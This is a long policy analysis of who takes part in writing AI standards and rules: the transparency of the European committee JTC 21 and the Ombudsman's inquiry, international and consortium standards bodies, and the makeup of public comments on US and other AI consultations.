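Most of this evidence comes from interviews by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and several of the interviewees were anonymous. The interviewees may also have remembered the most irritating meetings best. But the rules allow a company to have experts in several delegations, and a list of experts and their employers would quickly show how often this happens.

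### Why there is no official figure

No public list shows who sits on the committee, JTC 21, and whom they work for, and possibly nobody has compiled a complete one. Experts join mostly through their national standards bodies, which are in a position to know whom they appointed. The central register lists only each expert's name, contact details and national body, so even someone who logs in can't tell whether a French expert works for Microsoft or for a university, unless her email address shows it.

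CEN and CENELEC do not publish the register, and JTC 21's secretariat did not respond when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for a list of participants. In January 2025 the Commission cited data protection and copyright as the reasons for not making member lists and minutes public. Copyright is a reasonable ground for withholding a document, but it hardly explains withholding the names of members' employers. Data protection is a better argument because the list contains personal details, but a table of employers without members' names would avoid most of that problem.

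The European Commission also pointed out that anyone interested can register with a national body, ask to take part and read the documents. This may suit people who want to join, but it doesn't help journalists or researchers, because the code of conduct restricts what they can pass on once they have joined. A member from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents took nine months, and that under the confidentiality rules "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee".

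In May 2025 the group then asked the Commission, under the EU's law on access to documents, for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. The Commission's digital department answered in August that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations.

The answer about affiliations is consistent with what the register contains. The answer about minutes is odder, because the Commission itself says that CEN-CENELEC uploads them to its platform after each meeting, and that five officials from the unit that oversees the AI Act, along with a few of their colleagues, can open JTC 21's folders there. The Commission argues that the documents originate with CEN-CENELEC and stay on that platform. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the Commission "holds" documents that its staff can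 read on another organisation's platform. The group could have asked the Commission to reconsider, which is the normal step before going to court, but the Commission received no such request.

CEN and CENELEC reply that they have been more open about AI than about other subjects. JTC 21 has its own website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. In autumn 2024 Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, published a progress chart of several dozen work items, a step he called highly unusual for a standards committee. Outsiders can use these sources to follow the standards, but not to find out who is writing them.

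### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025, while it was still waiting for an answer to its request for documents. It wanted the Commission to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups, the panels that advise it on new laws. The Commission would have to disclose the affiliations, minutes and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance between interests.

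Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission thirteen questions, including how many members of JTC 21 represented industry, consultancies, public authorities, civil society and universities. She also asked to inspect a list of the members' names and affiliations. The Commission had told the group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it, and Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

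The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It now accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting, and said the complaint had quoted its earlier answer incompletely. It had no official statistics on the members' interests, so it cited the survey.

The European Commission rejected the proposal to apply the rules for expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission argued that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive JTC 21 of expertise it needs. That is a good objection to the conflict-of-interest rule, but JTC 21 could publish its members' employers, and consultants could name their clients, without excluding anybody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. CEN-CENELEC's members sell standards,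 so they might reasonably worry about giving away drafts, but a list of employers seems unlikely to reduce their sales.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wrote to the Commission on 30 April 2026 that important questions about transparency also remained, though she thanked it for explaining how it monitored the work and what it had done to include more people. She asked for a meeting before 16 June. Her staff wanted to know whether the Commission could legally require the standards bodies to be more open, and how it would handle requests for documents about the drafting.

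The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviewed their standards before approving them. She also noted its work to involve more of civil society. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

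The Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, but she supported the complainant on the need for more openness. Her finding doesn't cover CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies outside her remit, and it doesn't settle whether companies dominate JTC 21. Her suggestions aren't binding on the Commission or the standards bodies.

A change in the law could achieve more. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission had proposed a replacement for the 2012 regulation on standard-setting. The European Parliament and the member states could use the negotiations to require standards bodies to publish who their experts work for.

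### How much industry does the committee need?

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission defended the large industry presence. It argued that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes technical experts who know the industry. Companies are also the main users of the standards, because they need the presumption of conformity. The Commission therefore considered it reasonable for them to take an active part.

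This argument has a lot of merit. A log format that no existing system can produce would be useless, and the engineers who run such systems are likely to notice the problem first. But the argument supports having industry experts on the committee, not any particular number of them, and it doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know who they are. Some technical experts also work at universities, even if they know less about running a commercial product.

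Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the AI Act requires a different kind of standard. Harmonised standards used to cover matters such as whether a toy would catch fire. For AI, they must also protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, and engineers have no special authority on how much discrimination is acceptable. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, who has long experience of European standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that writing technical details into standards had some advantages, but that lawmakers could not hand decisions about fundamental rights to private organisations. Shrishak thought industry had already won the main argument by persuading legislators that a social issue was a technical one.

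European Ombudsman Anjinho took a similar view of the task when she opened the inquiry, writing that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, is a good test of this disagreement. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, imagines a tool that screens 100 job applicants who wear blue shoes and 100 who wear red. Fifty of the blue-shoe applicants and 20 of the red-shoe applicants are qualified. If the tool recommends 30 people from each group, both groups get the same share of recommendations, but at least ten of the recommended red-shoe applicants are unqualified. If it instead recommends 80% of the qualified people in each group, 40 blue and 16 red, qualified people have the same chance whatever their shoes, but the blue group gets two and a half times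 as many recommendations.

Mathematicians have shown that a tool generally can't satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once when the groups differ like this. An engineer can prove this to the committee and calculate the trade-offs of each option, but she can't prove which option is right, because that depends on what people think a fair hiring process is for.

JTC 21's draft, which opened for public comment in October 2026, does not impose a single idea of fairness. According to Napolitano, it requires the provider to identify the groups at risk, pick and justify a measure for each risk, and decide before running the tests how much error to tolerate. The provider records all this in a "bias profile". The committee has therefore left much of the decision about what counts as fair to the company that sells the tool.

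That may be sensible, since a fair test for a hiring tool may not suit a tool that grades exams. But under the draft, only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, so a rejected applicant has no right to see which definition of fairness the company picked. The Commission's argument about expertise is strong when the committee works out how to measure bias, but much weaker when it decides who may read the results, because a job applicant knows at least as much about that as an engineer does.

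## Who takes part in international AI standards bodies and industry consortia?

JTC 21's worldwide counterpart is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a joint committee on AI that two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, set up in 2017. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the Commission would not accept for the AI Act. In other fields, though, Europe uses many of the two bodies' standards. According to ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), about 40% of the harmonised standards that support EU laws are identical or nearly identical to ISO or IEC standards.

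### The countries in SC 42

Countries are members of SC 42 through their national standards bodies. Participating members vote on drafts, while observers only follow the work and comment. Each participating member has one vote, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's.

In 2019 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 had 22 voting members: thirteen European countries, Russia, Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United States. No country in Africa or Latin America had a vote, though Argentina, Kenya, Mexico and South Africa were observers. By September 2025 the committee had more than doubled in size, to 49 voting members and 26 observers, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), and about a third of all its members were developing countries.

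A country benefits less from its vote if its experts can't keep up with the work. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* Some of them said that countries in the Global North sent far larger delegations and spoke more, while members from the Global South often abstained because they had been less involved.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* records beside each name whether the person has followed up on an offer to contribute. Three of the first four experts in the group on foundational standards had offered to work on particular documents and then sent "no further response". In a later version, one of the three had replied and another was due for removal after leaving his employer. These entries are too few to represent the whole Indian delegation, but SC 42's total of more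 than 800 experts likewise counts everyone registered, whether or not they contribute. About 250 people attend its plenary meetings, half of them online. Many of the others may be active in working groups, where most of the drafting happens, and some have probably stopped taking part.

China has no shortage of participants. More than 100 of the registered experts are Chinese, according to *SAC/SC42 2nd Standards Week 2025* (2026) from SESEC, a European office that follows standards work in China. China's AI committee, which mirrors SC 42, brought together over 400 people from government, industry and universities for three days of meetings in December 2025. One of the committee's working groups has led six published international standards, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025).

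This effort extends well beyond AI. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards development organisations in an era of strategic competition* finds that China is now the most active participant across ISO and IEC, while American engagement has levelled off or declined. Each country has one vote however many experts it sends, but a larger delegation can write more proposals and attend more meetings.

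Despite these figures, few of SC 42's leaders are Chinese. The chair and the committee manager are both American. The committee has five working groups of its own and six active joint groups with other committees, and it supplies a convenor to run the meetings of each. In September 2025 three of these eleven convenors came from Ireland, two from Japan, and one each from Britain, China, France, Italy, Switzerland and the United States. The only convenor from Africa was a South African who represented a partner committee in a joint group on language processing.

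Editors, who maintain a draft's text and add the agreed changes, may matter more than convenors. In October 2020 SC 42 reappointed nine people to edit eleven projects (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). British editors had four of the projects, French and German editors two each, and editors from China, India and Japan one each. None of the nine was American. The list is old, and the committee had 61 active projects by 2025, but it shows that a country can have many of the editors without having many of the experts.

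### Whom the experts work for

All these lists sort people by country, which is often a poor guide to whose interests they have in mind. Roberts and Ziosi point out that, for many standards bodies, there is hardly any public data on which organisations proposed a standard or helped to draft it. SC 42's plan lists each officer's national body but not their employer.

Sometimes another document names an employer that the plan leaves out. The plan lists Marta Janczarski, who runs the working group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001, under Ireland. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) thanks an adviser of the same name, presumably the same person, and describes her as a National Standards Officer at Microsoft. This is not improper, since convenors need employers. But someone who read only the plan would take her role as a sign of confidence in Irish expertise.

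In the United States, INCITS administers the national group for SC 42. ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2024) lists its contact at the address of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies. This shows who administers the group, but not who sits in it or how it votes. In China, Huawei briefed the national committee in spring 2026 on progress in SC 42, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Artificial Intelligence April Updates* (2026). The Indian list is more helpful because it names employers. It includes a professor at a public university, staff of the non-profit Wadhwani AI and someone taking part in a personal capacity.

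Several of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that some large technology companies place experts in more than one national committee. Members of JTC 21 have complained of the same thing. It could matter more in SC 42, because a small country's vote there counts as much as a large one's and its committee takes fewer people to persuade. The interviews don't establish how often companies do this or whether it has ever changed a ballot.

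*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) raises a different concern, that SC 42's members mostly lack deep technical expertise in AI because they are general standards organisations. That is true of the national bodies, but the engineers and academics they send write the standards, and some of them know a great deal about AI. It is more doubtful whether enough of them have worked on the most advanced models.

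### Seats without a vote

As in JTC 21, international organisations can take part in SC 42 as liaisons, which may comment but not vote. A category A liaison takes part in the committee's work in general, and a category C liaison joins a particular working group.

In June 2026 ISO listed 26 category A and three category C liaisons. Many are public bodies, such as the European Commission, the OECD and UNESCO, or industry groups, such as the Cloud Security Alliance and MedTech Europe. Perhaps three or four of the 29 represent the public. Consumers International represents consumers, ETUC represents workers, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law represents civil society. The Partnership on AI is a less clear case because its members include both companies and non-profits.

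These seats are harder to get than the equivalent ones in Europe. An Annex III organisation has the right to join any CEN-CENELEC committee, where it can give a formal opinion on a draft but cannot vote. In ISO and the IEC, it has to apply to each committee separately, and the committee's members vote on the application with no deadline. ECOS reports that some committees have rejected applications from ETUC, Small Business Standards and ECOS itself, but ETUC and Small Business Standards both have seats on SC 42.

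Even a group with full rights in Europe can lose influence when the work moves to the international level. An agreement between CEN and ISO lets them develop a standard together with ISO in the lead. European groups may then comment in the public enquiry, but they cannot attend the meeting where ISO decides what to do with their comments. ECOS, whose report describes this problem, has an obvious interest in drawing attention to it, but CEN and CENELEC supported the work on the report, which makes it hard to dismiss as biased.

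Consumer interests make up less than 1% of the stakeholders that ISO has recorded in its technical bodies. That figure covers many subjects besides AI, so it may not describe SC 42. In 2024 the committee recognised that it should involve more consumer and societal groups, and a year later it reported the challenge as resolved. As evidence it cited a project proposed by the OECD, a plan to work with the World Economic Forum, and more member countries, but no consumer groups.

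### Bodies that individuals can join

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also writes AI standards, including IEEE 7003 on handling bias. Many of its working groups admit individuals, who can join without being appointed by a national body or sent by an employer. Other IEEE projects are open only to organisations, which have one vote each. Participants must state their affiliation, so the rest of the group knows whom they work for.

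People who join as individuals don't need to find a sponsor, but they still have to put in the hours of work. Individual membership can also hide a company's influence if ten of its employees join separately, although others can notice this from the members' declared affiliations.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the technical standards for web pages and browsers, publishes the names and affiliations of the people in its groups. It is not an AI body, so its membership doesn't show who writes AI standards. But *Who shapes Web standards?* (Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz, 2025) uses these records to examine participation in a way that nobody outside JTC 21 or SC 42 can for those committees.

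They downloaded the participant lists of 195 groups in July 2024 and counted how many representatives each organisation had. They then used a language model to sort W3C's member organisations into categories such as large companies, small companies, universities and governments. When they checked 60 of its answers by hand, 87% were right.

W3C restricts its chartered groups to members, staff and invited experts. These groups include the working groups, the only ones that can issue standards. W3C's other groups are open to anyone and often develop ideas that a working group later takes up. In the chartered groups, half of all representatives came from 20 of 397 organisations. Xavier and colleagues also calculated the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is zero when every organisation has the same number of representatives and approaches one when a single organisation has them all. It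 was 0.44 in the open groups and 0.68 in the chartered ones. They estimate a 1.1% probability of a figure that high arising by chance, and they suspect that W3C's membership fee keeps smaller organisations out.

The big organisations are most dominant in the groups that write the standards. Google had 693 representatives across all groups, about three times as many as Microsoft, which came second. Large companies supplied 69% of the members' representatives, and organisations headquartered in the United States supplied 66%.

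Xavier and colleagues then looked for sets of groups that tended to attract the same organisations. They found five: core web technology with advertising and privacy, high-performance applications, digital credentials with connected devices, accessibility, and payments. Big companies clustered in the first, while the third drew relatively more small organisations. Most members concentrated on a single area, so a charity that cares about blind users can do serious work on accessibility without having to match Google's participation everywhere else. This is more encouraging than the overall count, and it would not have been visible in a list of members that left out their groups.

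A headcount is only a rough measure of influence. The study didn't measure who edited drafts or chaired groups, and it covers only one point in time. Still, a table of employers and working groups would allow the same analysis of JTC 21.

### Which bodies do the experts trust?

Roberts and Ziosi wanted to know which institutions could write useful standards for advanced AI. They chose their 50 interviewees to cover as wide a range of views as possible, including people who write standards, people in rival organisations such as consortia, and people in governments and companies who have to use the standards. The wide range was sensible because standards writers have a stake in the answer. One interviewee said that to some of them, "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". A sample chosen this way is good for finding out what the arguments are, but not how many experts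 hold each view.

The interviews focused on fairness in large language models. Interviewees said that governments and industry respected ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, for their established procedures. Interviewees also valued the three bodies' broad international membership and record of producing standards that people use. One said they had never worked on a more diverse set of standards than those for AI.

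They had much less confidence in these bodies on new problems. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop, and developers may update a language model many times in that period. Much of the existing work on bias also assumes a system that sorts people into categories, such as "interview" and "reject". Fairness is harder to define for a paragraph of text. Standards bodies need consensus, so they struggle when researchers haven't reached one.

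They also struggle when countries want different things. In the United States, a common rule of thumb is that a selection process may be discriminatory if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most favoured group. One interviewee said that deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. An international committee can avoid such conflicts by describing a procedure and letting others choose the rule, roughly as JTC 21 has done in its draft on bias.

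Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the formal bodies should concentrate on settled, "trailing-edge" matters, such as how a company organises its risk management. They would leave the detailed, fast-changing specifications to consortia and government AI safety institutes. For example, an ISO standard could require a developer to evaluate its model, and a consortium could supply the test. This division of labour is their own proposal, based on what the interviewees said about each institution's strengths.

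The interviewees said that civil society, small and medium-sized companies and the Global South were under-represented in the formal bodies, mainly because of the time and money involved. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another contrasted well-paid people from Big Tech who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. The difference in available time is real, although 80 hours sounds like an exaggeration.

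Some also said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because new members who could attend only some meetings reopened questions that the others had nearly settled. Supporters of wider participation tend not to mention this drawback. It also affects civil society groups, since a longer process is harder for a small organisation to follow.

Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other leading AI developers were largely missing. This was the most surprising absence, because on Olson's theory the few companies that build the largest models should be the keenest to attend. These companies have no tradition of standards work and, unlike the makers of phones or routers, can sell their products without agreeing on a standard. They preferred to work in newer bodies that move faster. Their absence still fits Olson's theory if they have an easier way to get what they want.

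### The consortia

Five consortia now do much of this newer work. The membership figures in the table are for the dates shown, and some will have changed since.

| Consortium | Members | Who pays and decides | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI consortium (2024) | More than 200 at launch, including companies, universities and civil society | Members sign a research agreement with NIST, a US government agency, which decides what to publish | Advice on NIST's guidelines and tests |
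| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, then Amazon and Meta from 2024 | Member companies fund and govern it | Technical reports on safety practices |
| MLCommons (2020) | More than 125 members and affiliates by 2025, mostly companies and universities | Working groups write the tests under a board | Benchmarks for the speed and safety of AI systems |
| Coalition for Secure AI (2024) | 14 founding sponsors, all companies | Sponsors pay and have the seats on the governing board, but outsiders can contribute to technical work | Security guidance and tools |
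| Agentic AI Foundation (2025) | Eight companies in the top tier at launch, with others in two lower tiers | Members pay by tier; a board controls the budget and admits projects, whose maintainers make the technical decisions | Open software and protocols for AI agents |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were early members of the Frontier Model Forum, the Coalition for Secure AI and the Agentic AI Foundation. A company can therefore be a founder of several consortia while having little visible presence in SC 42.

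There is a good case for letting these companies develop specifications through consortia. Knowledge of how an advanced model fails comes mostly from the people who build and test it, and many of their findings are too new for a committee that takes three years to produce a standard. A consortium can publish a test, discover that developers have learned to game it, and replace it before a formal standard would have reached its first ballot. A bad specification also does less damage if it is voluntary. Roberts and Ziosi say that consortia and safety institutes have highly competent technical teams and work more closely with developers than the formal bodies do.

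The objection to consortia is that the public isn't represented in them. Someone rejected by a hiring tool, for example, can't join the Frontier Model Forum, because its members are companies that develop frontier models. The formal standards bodies are hard to join, but they hold public enquiries and national votes, and in Europe they have a legal duty to encourage participation. A consortium can drop a subject because its members find it awkward, and outsiders may never know that anyone raised it.

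How serious this is depends on what the consortium makes. Roberts and Ziosi distinguish standards that let products work together from standards that prevent harm to other people. The Agentic AI Foundation's best-known project, the Model Context Protocol, is of the first kind. It lets AI agents connect to other software, and a company that wrote it badly would soon get complaints from its own customers. Safety practices are of the second kind. If the members of the Frontier Model Forum agree on a weak test for dangerous capabilities, much of the resulting risk falls on people who aren't members. The members have reasons to be careful, including their reputations and the threat of regulation, and their staff may want to avoid a disaster. But these reasons are weaker than the incentives to make products work together.

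Consortia differ in how much they shut the public out. NIST, a government agency, runs a consortium that admitted civil society groups from the start. The Coalition for Secure AI and the Agentic AI Foundation do much of their technical work in public online repositories, where anyone with the skills can read a proposal and object to it. Open repositories suit programmers much better than trade unionists, and they don't give anyone a say over the budget. W3C is also a consortium, and its records of who takes part are better than JTC 21's, so consortia that keep this information secret do so by choice.

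A consortium's document can also become an international standard. ISO and the IEC let outside organisations submit a finished specification for approval, which is faster than starting from nothing. The Linux Foundation hosts the Agentic AI Foundation. ANSI (2026) reports that a Linux Foundation executive, at an event that year, presented a method for writing specifications on the platforms software developers already use, with an optional route into SC 42's parent committee. Roberts and Ziosi warn that such shortcuts get less scrutiny and so make it easier for companies to capture the result. A consumer group with a liaison seat would not see the text until people it had no way of joining had made the main choices.

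## Who answers government consultations on AI?

A government consultation is easier to join than a standards committee or a consortium. From 6 February to 15 March 2025, the White House took public comments on what should go into its AI Action Plan, a statement of the new administration's priorities.

NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies, published 10,068 of them after removing duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. Identical form letters may therefore be missing, so the total is not really comparable with Krawiec's count of comments on the Volcker rule, most of which were form letters.

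Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science office, said in a statement that the "huge volume" of comments reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI. The response was large for a consultation on AI, but the five Biden-era climate and energy rules averaged about as many comments each.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that works on innovation policy, used AI to read all the submissions. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), 9,313 of them, or about 93%, came from individuals. Around 40% of these people gave either no name or an obvious pseudonym. Over 90% of the individual submissions were extremely short and negative in tone, with no policy content, and about 95% concerned AI and copyright, often its effect on artists. IFP then extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organisations,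 which it thought most likely to contain policy ideas.

Those two groups add up to 10,034, which leaves 34 submissions unaccounted for. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 755 submissions from companies, non-profits, academics, professional associations and state or local governments. Subtracting IFP's count of individuals from the total also leaves 755, so the missing 34 probably came from organisations that IFP judged to have offered no policy ideas.

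### How few individuals wrote about anything but copyright

If 95% of the 9,313 individuals wrote about copyright, about 466 did not. IFP's figure is approximate, and a true share between 94.5% and 95.5% would mean roughly 420 to 510 people. In a country of some 340 million, fewer individuals than organisations sent the White House a comment that was not about copyright. Some of the copyright comments presumably mentioned other worries, such as jobs, so more than 466 people may have raised another subject.

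It is less clear how many of the 466 submissions offered any policy content. If they were as brief and general as individual submissions overall, fewer than 47 did. The number may be higher, since people who write to the White House about a specific topic such as power lines probably have something specific to say about it. But even if all 466 were excellent, organisations would still have sent more material on chips, energy, research, testing and every other topic in the plan.

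The comments are therefore a poor guide to what Americans think about AI, because the commenters chose to comment. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) calls them "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", but no random sample of the public would put copyright so far ahead of everything else. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, who were worried about jobs, human autonomy, democracy and human rights.

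The organisations had a wider range of concerns. IFP found that their most common subjects were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. Universities focused more on basic science, think tanks on security and export controls, and advocacy groups on ethics and civil rights. Companies that build the most advanced models wrote more than others about infrastructure and deregulation, and tended to avoid civil rights and evidence of risks.

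Organisations also knew what the White House wanted to hear. Tech Brew (2025) noted that the administration had already committed to American leadership in AI and to sparing companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all presented their proposals as matters of national security, and the word "freedom" appears 22 times in OpenAI's 15-page proposal.

For more than a month after the deadline, outsiders could read little beyond the letters that companies and advocacy groups had posted themselves. The IAPP reported that the government's website recorded over 8,700 comments on 18 March but displayed none of them, so early press coverage relied on those letters.

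### How IFP counted, and what could go wrong

IFP used AI to extract specific recommendations from each submission and tagged each recommendation with one or more of 20 topics. It also recorded which part of the government each was addressed to, and grouped recommendations that were much the same within the main topics. The Open Source Initiative found three recommendations in the database from a comment it had submitted jointly with another foundation, including one to encourage the development and adoption of open-source AI.

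Organisations made between six and seven recommendations on average. A company with a large policy department can easily make thirty, while a small charity may make one, so the total of 4,784 measures how much the organisations asked for, not how many of them supported an idea. The total also depends on how the AI divides sentences. It could count a request to fund chip research and train more engineers as one recommendation or two.

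The split between individuals and organisations is probably the most reliable of the figures. NITRD's list of submissions can be filtered by type of respondent, so IFP and the IAPP may both have started from official labels.

The claim that over 90% of individuals had nothing substantive to offer is much less reliable. Carvão and colleagues ran the same 10,068 submissions through a different AI model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and told it to discard any that were unserious, off-topic or too vague. It discarded 485, whereas IFP's figure implies that at least 8,380 had nothing substantive to offer.

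The two analyses almost certainly use different definitions of a substantive comment. Carvão and colleagues kept any comment with a substantive opinion on AI policy and excluded ones such as "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" An illustrator who writes two sentences demanding that companies pay for the pictures they train on has expressed an opinion on policy, but has not explained how the payments would work. IFP presumably classified thousands of comments like hers as non-substantive. The choice of definition therefore determines whether thousands of people making the same demand count as having said something substantive.

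Category labels can also mislead readers about who responded. Carvão and colleagues sorted the comments they kept into 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 (97%) from "Civil Society". Their "Civil Society" category includes all private individuals, trade associations and companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase. Non-profit groups, the usual meaning of the term, were a small part of it.

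Carvão and colleagues published their full instructions to the model, which makes their work easier to check. They also compared Gemini's labels with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The labels matched about 99% of the time for the type of institution that wrote a comment, and about 85% of the time for the comment's general outlook, such as whether the writer put safety or speed first. The researchers still had to correct some labels by hand, such as one that attributed a Microsoft engineer's personal opinion to Microsoft.

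If a model mislabelled only 1% of the 9,313 individuals as organisations, it would add 93 false organisations to the 721 real ones, which could distort findings about organisations. Agreement between models doesn't rule out such errors, because they can make the same mistake. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had a model score submissions to the EU's consultation on the AI Act five times. The five sets of scores were nearly identical but barely matched the respondents' own survey answers.

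IFP's analysis gives no error rate. IFP could have dealt with most of these doubts by having people read a few hundred random submissions and publishing how often they disagreed with the AI. The finding about copyright is still unlikely to be far wrong, because comments about copyright are easy to recognise and the IAPP also found that nearly all the individuals raised the issue.

### Other consultations

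Few governments publish a good breakdown of who replied. Aaronson and Moreno sorted the respondents to three consultations by how the respondents described themselves. They chose these consultations partly because the governments had published the comments. The US consultation, run by the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, was about AI models that anyone can download and modify. Australia's was about responsible AI, and Colombia's was about its national AI roadmap.

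*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives rough shares for the main groups that responded when California asked for feedback on a draft report about the most advanced models. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* covers a second White House request, on the national plan for AI research. The figure for NIST's 2026 call on the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, comes from Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication that checked the official docket.

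| Consultation | Replies | Individuals | Companies and trade associations | Universities and think tanks | Non-profits | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent security, US (2026) | Over 930 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Responsible AI, Australia (2023) | 510 | 36% | 30% | 15% | 15% | 4% |
| AI research plan, US (2025) | 333 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Open models, US (2024) | 326 | 74% | 12% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
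| AI roadmap, Colombia (2024) | 73 | 1% | 25% | 58% | 4% | 12% |
| Frontier AI report, California (2025) | Over 60 | – | At least 25% | At least 25% | At least 25% | – |

A dash means no figure is available. The Australian shares cover the 447 submissions the government published, and Colombia's figure for companies includes unions.

Individuals sent three-quarters of the comments in the NTIA's consultation on open models, but almost none in Colombia's. The high American share does not mean that the NTIA reached the general public. It announced the consultation at Washington think tanks and in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and asked nine questions with 52 sub-questions, most of which people skipped. Aaronson and Moreno describe the respondents as insiders with a stake in the debate over open models. About a third of the individuals were anonymous, and they strongly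 favoured open systems. A programmer who builds on an open model could lose access to it if the government restricts such models, so she has a stronger reason to comment than most citizens.

Colombia's ministry gave people nine days to comment on its draft roadmap. It did not attach the draft to its call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry published the final version six days after the deadline. Only people who already followed the ministry's work were likely to reply within nine days, which may be why academics dominated the responses.

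Australia allowed two months for written submissions and also held a virtual town hall and eleven roundtables. These events drew 549 participants in all, slightly more than the number of written submissions. The government didn't release the participants' names, so outsiders can't tell how many also made written submissions. The consultation coincided with a royal commission's report on "Robodebt", a scheme that had unlawfully used an automated system to demand money back from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made people more willing to take part. Culpepper's theory would predict something similar, since the scandal had drawn public attention to an obscure administrative subject.

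All three governments have been faulted because less than 1% of the population replied. That standard is harsh, since one per cent of Americans would be more than three million people, and the NTIA could not have read their answers to 52 sub-questions with any care. It seems more useful to ask which kinds of people are missing. California received only about 60 submissions, but academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. However, the state had asked for feedback from a wide range of experts, so this was a balance among professionals. It also summarised the comments without naming who made them, as it had promised respondents, so readers cannot check whose suggestions it took up.

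### Why copyright fills the inbox and testing does not

The White House's two requests of 2025 are useful to compare because the same office ran both. The request on the Action Plan drew 10,068 replies. The request on the research plan opened six weeks after the first one closed and drew 333, about a thirtieth as many. NITRD had announced that it would consider the earlier comments again, so some organisations may have seen no need to write twice. The subject was also less interesting to the public. Few people have an opinion on federal research priorities for the next three to five years, and the request had no obvious place for complaints about lost work, such as an illustrator's lost commissions.

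The illustrator knows that the copyright question affects her. She may have recognised her own style in generated pictures and lost customers to them. In the earlier formula, her stake (*S*) is large and her cost (*C*) is tiny, since writing "companies should not use my work without asking" takes a minute and no technical knowledge. She would also have heard about the dispute. Google and OpenAI asked the White House to let them train models on copyrighted works without permission, and the IAPP reported that a newspaper chain and members of Hollywood opposed them, some in an open letter.

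Concern about jobs also moves some people to comment. Carvão and colleagues describe a group of 463 comments that strongly opposed the direction of AI but made no detailed recommendations. Their themes included job loss, theft from artists and damage to the environment. In *Whose Voice Counts?* (2026), Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues used a statistical method to identify words that tend to occur together. They found that individuals mostly wrote about AI's impact on life, while other groups were more concerned with its development. They think the finished plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns.

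Ordinary people have much less to say about testing, reporting and security. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* sought the views of industry, academia and the security community. In the Federal Register (2026), NIST encouraged respondents to supply "concrete examples, best practices, case studies" and recommendations from their experience of developing and deploying agents. Someone who has never deployed an agent has no case study to send. Unlike the illustrator, who can identify her loss, people whose bank details a hijacked agent will leak next year don't yet know they will be affected.

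Still, NIST received over 930 comments, nearly three times as many as the NTIA received on open models, so a security consultation can attract many comments. Far fewer commenters seem to have addressed the questions in detail. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* counts "over 80 substantive comments" filed in March 2026. That would be about 9% of the total, close to the 7% of Action Plan submissions that came from organisations. The Institute did not explain what it considered substantive, and its count may miss some good earlier comments, because NIST had been accepting them since January.

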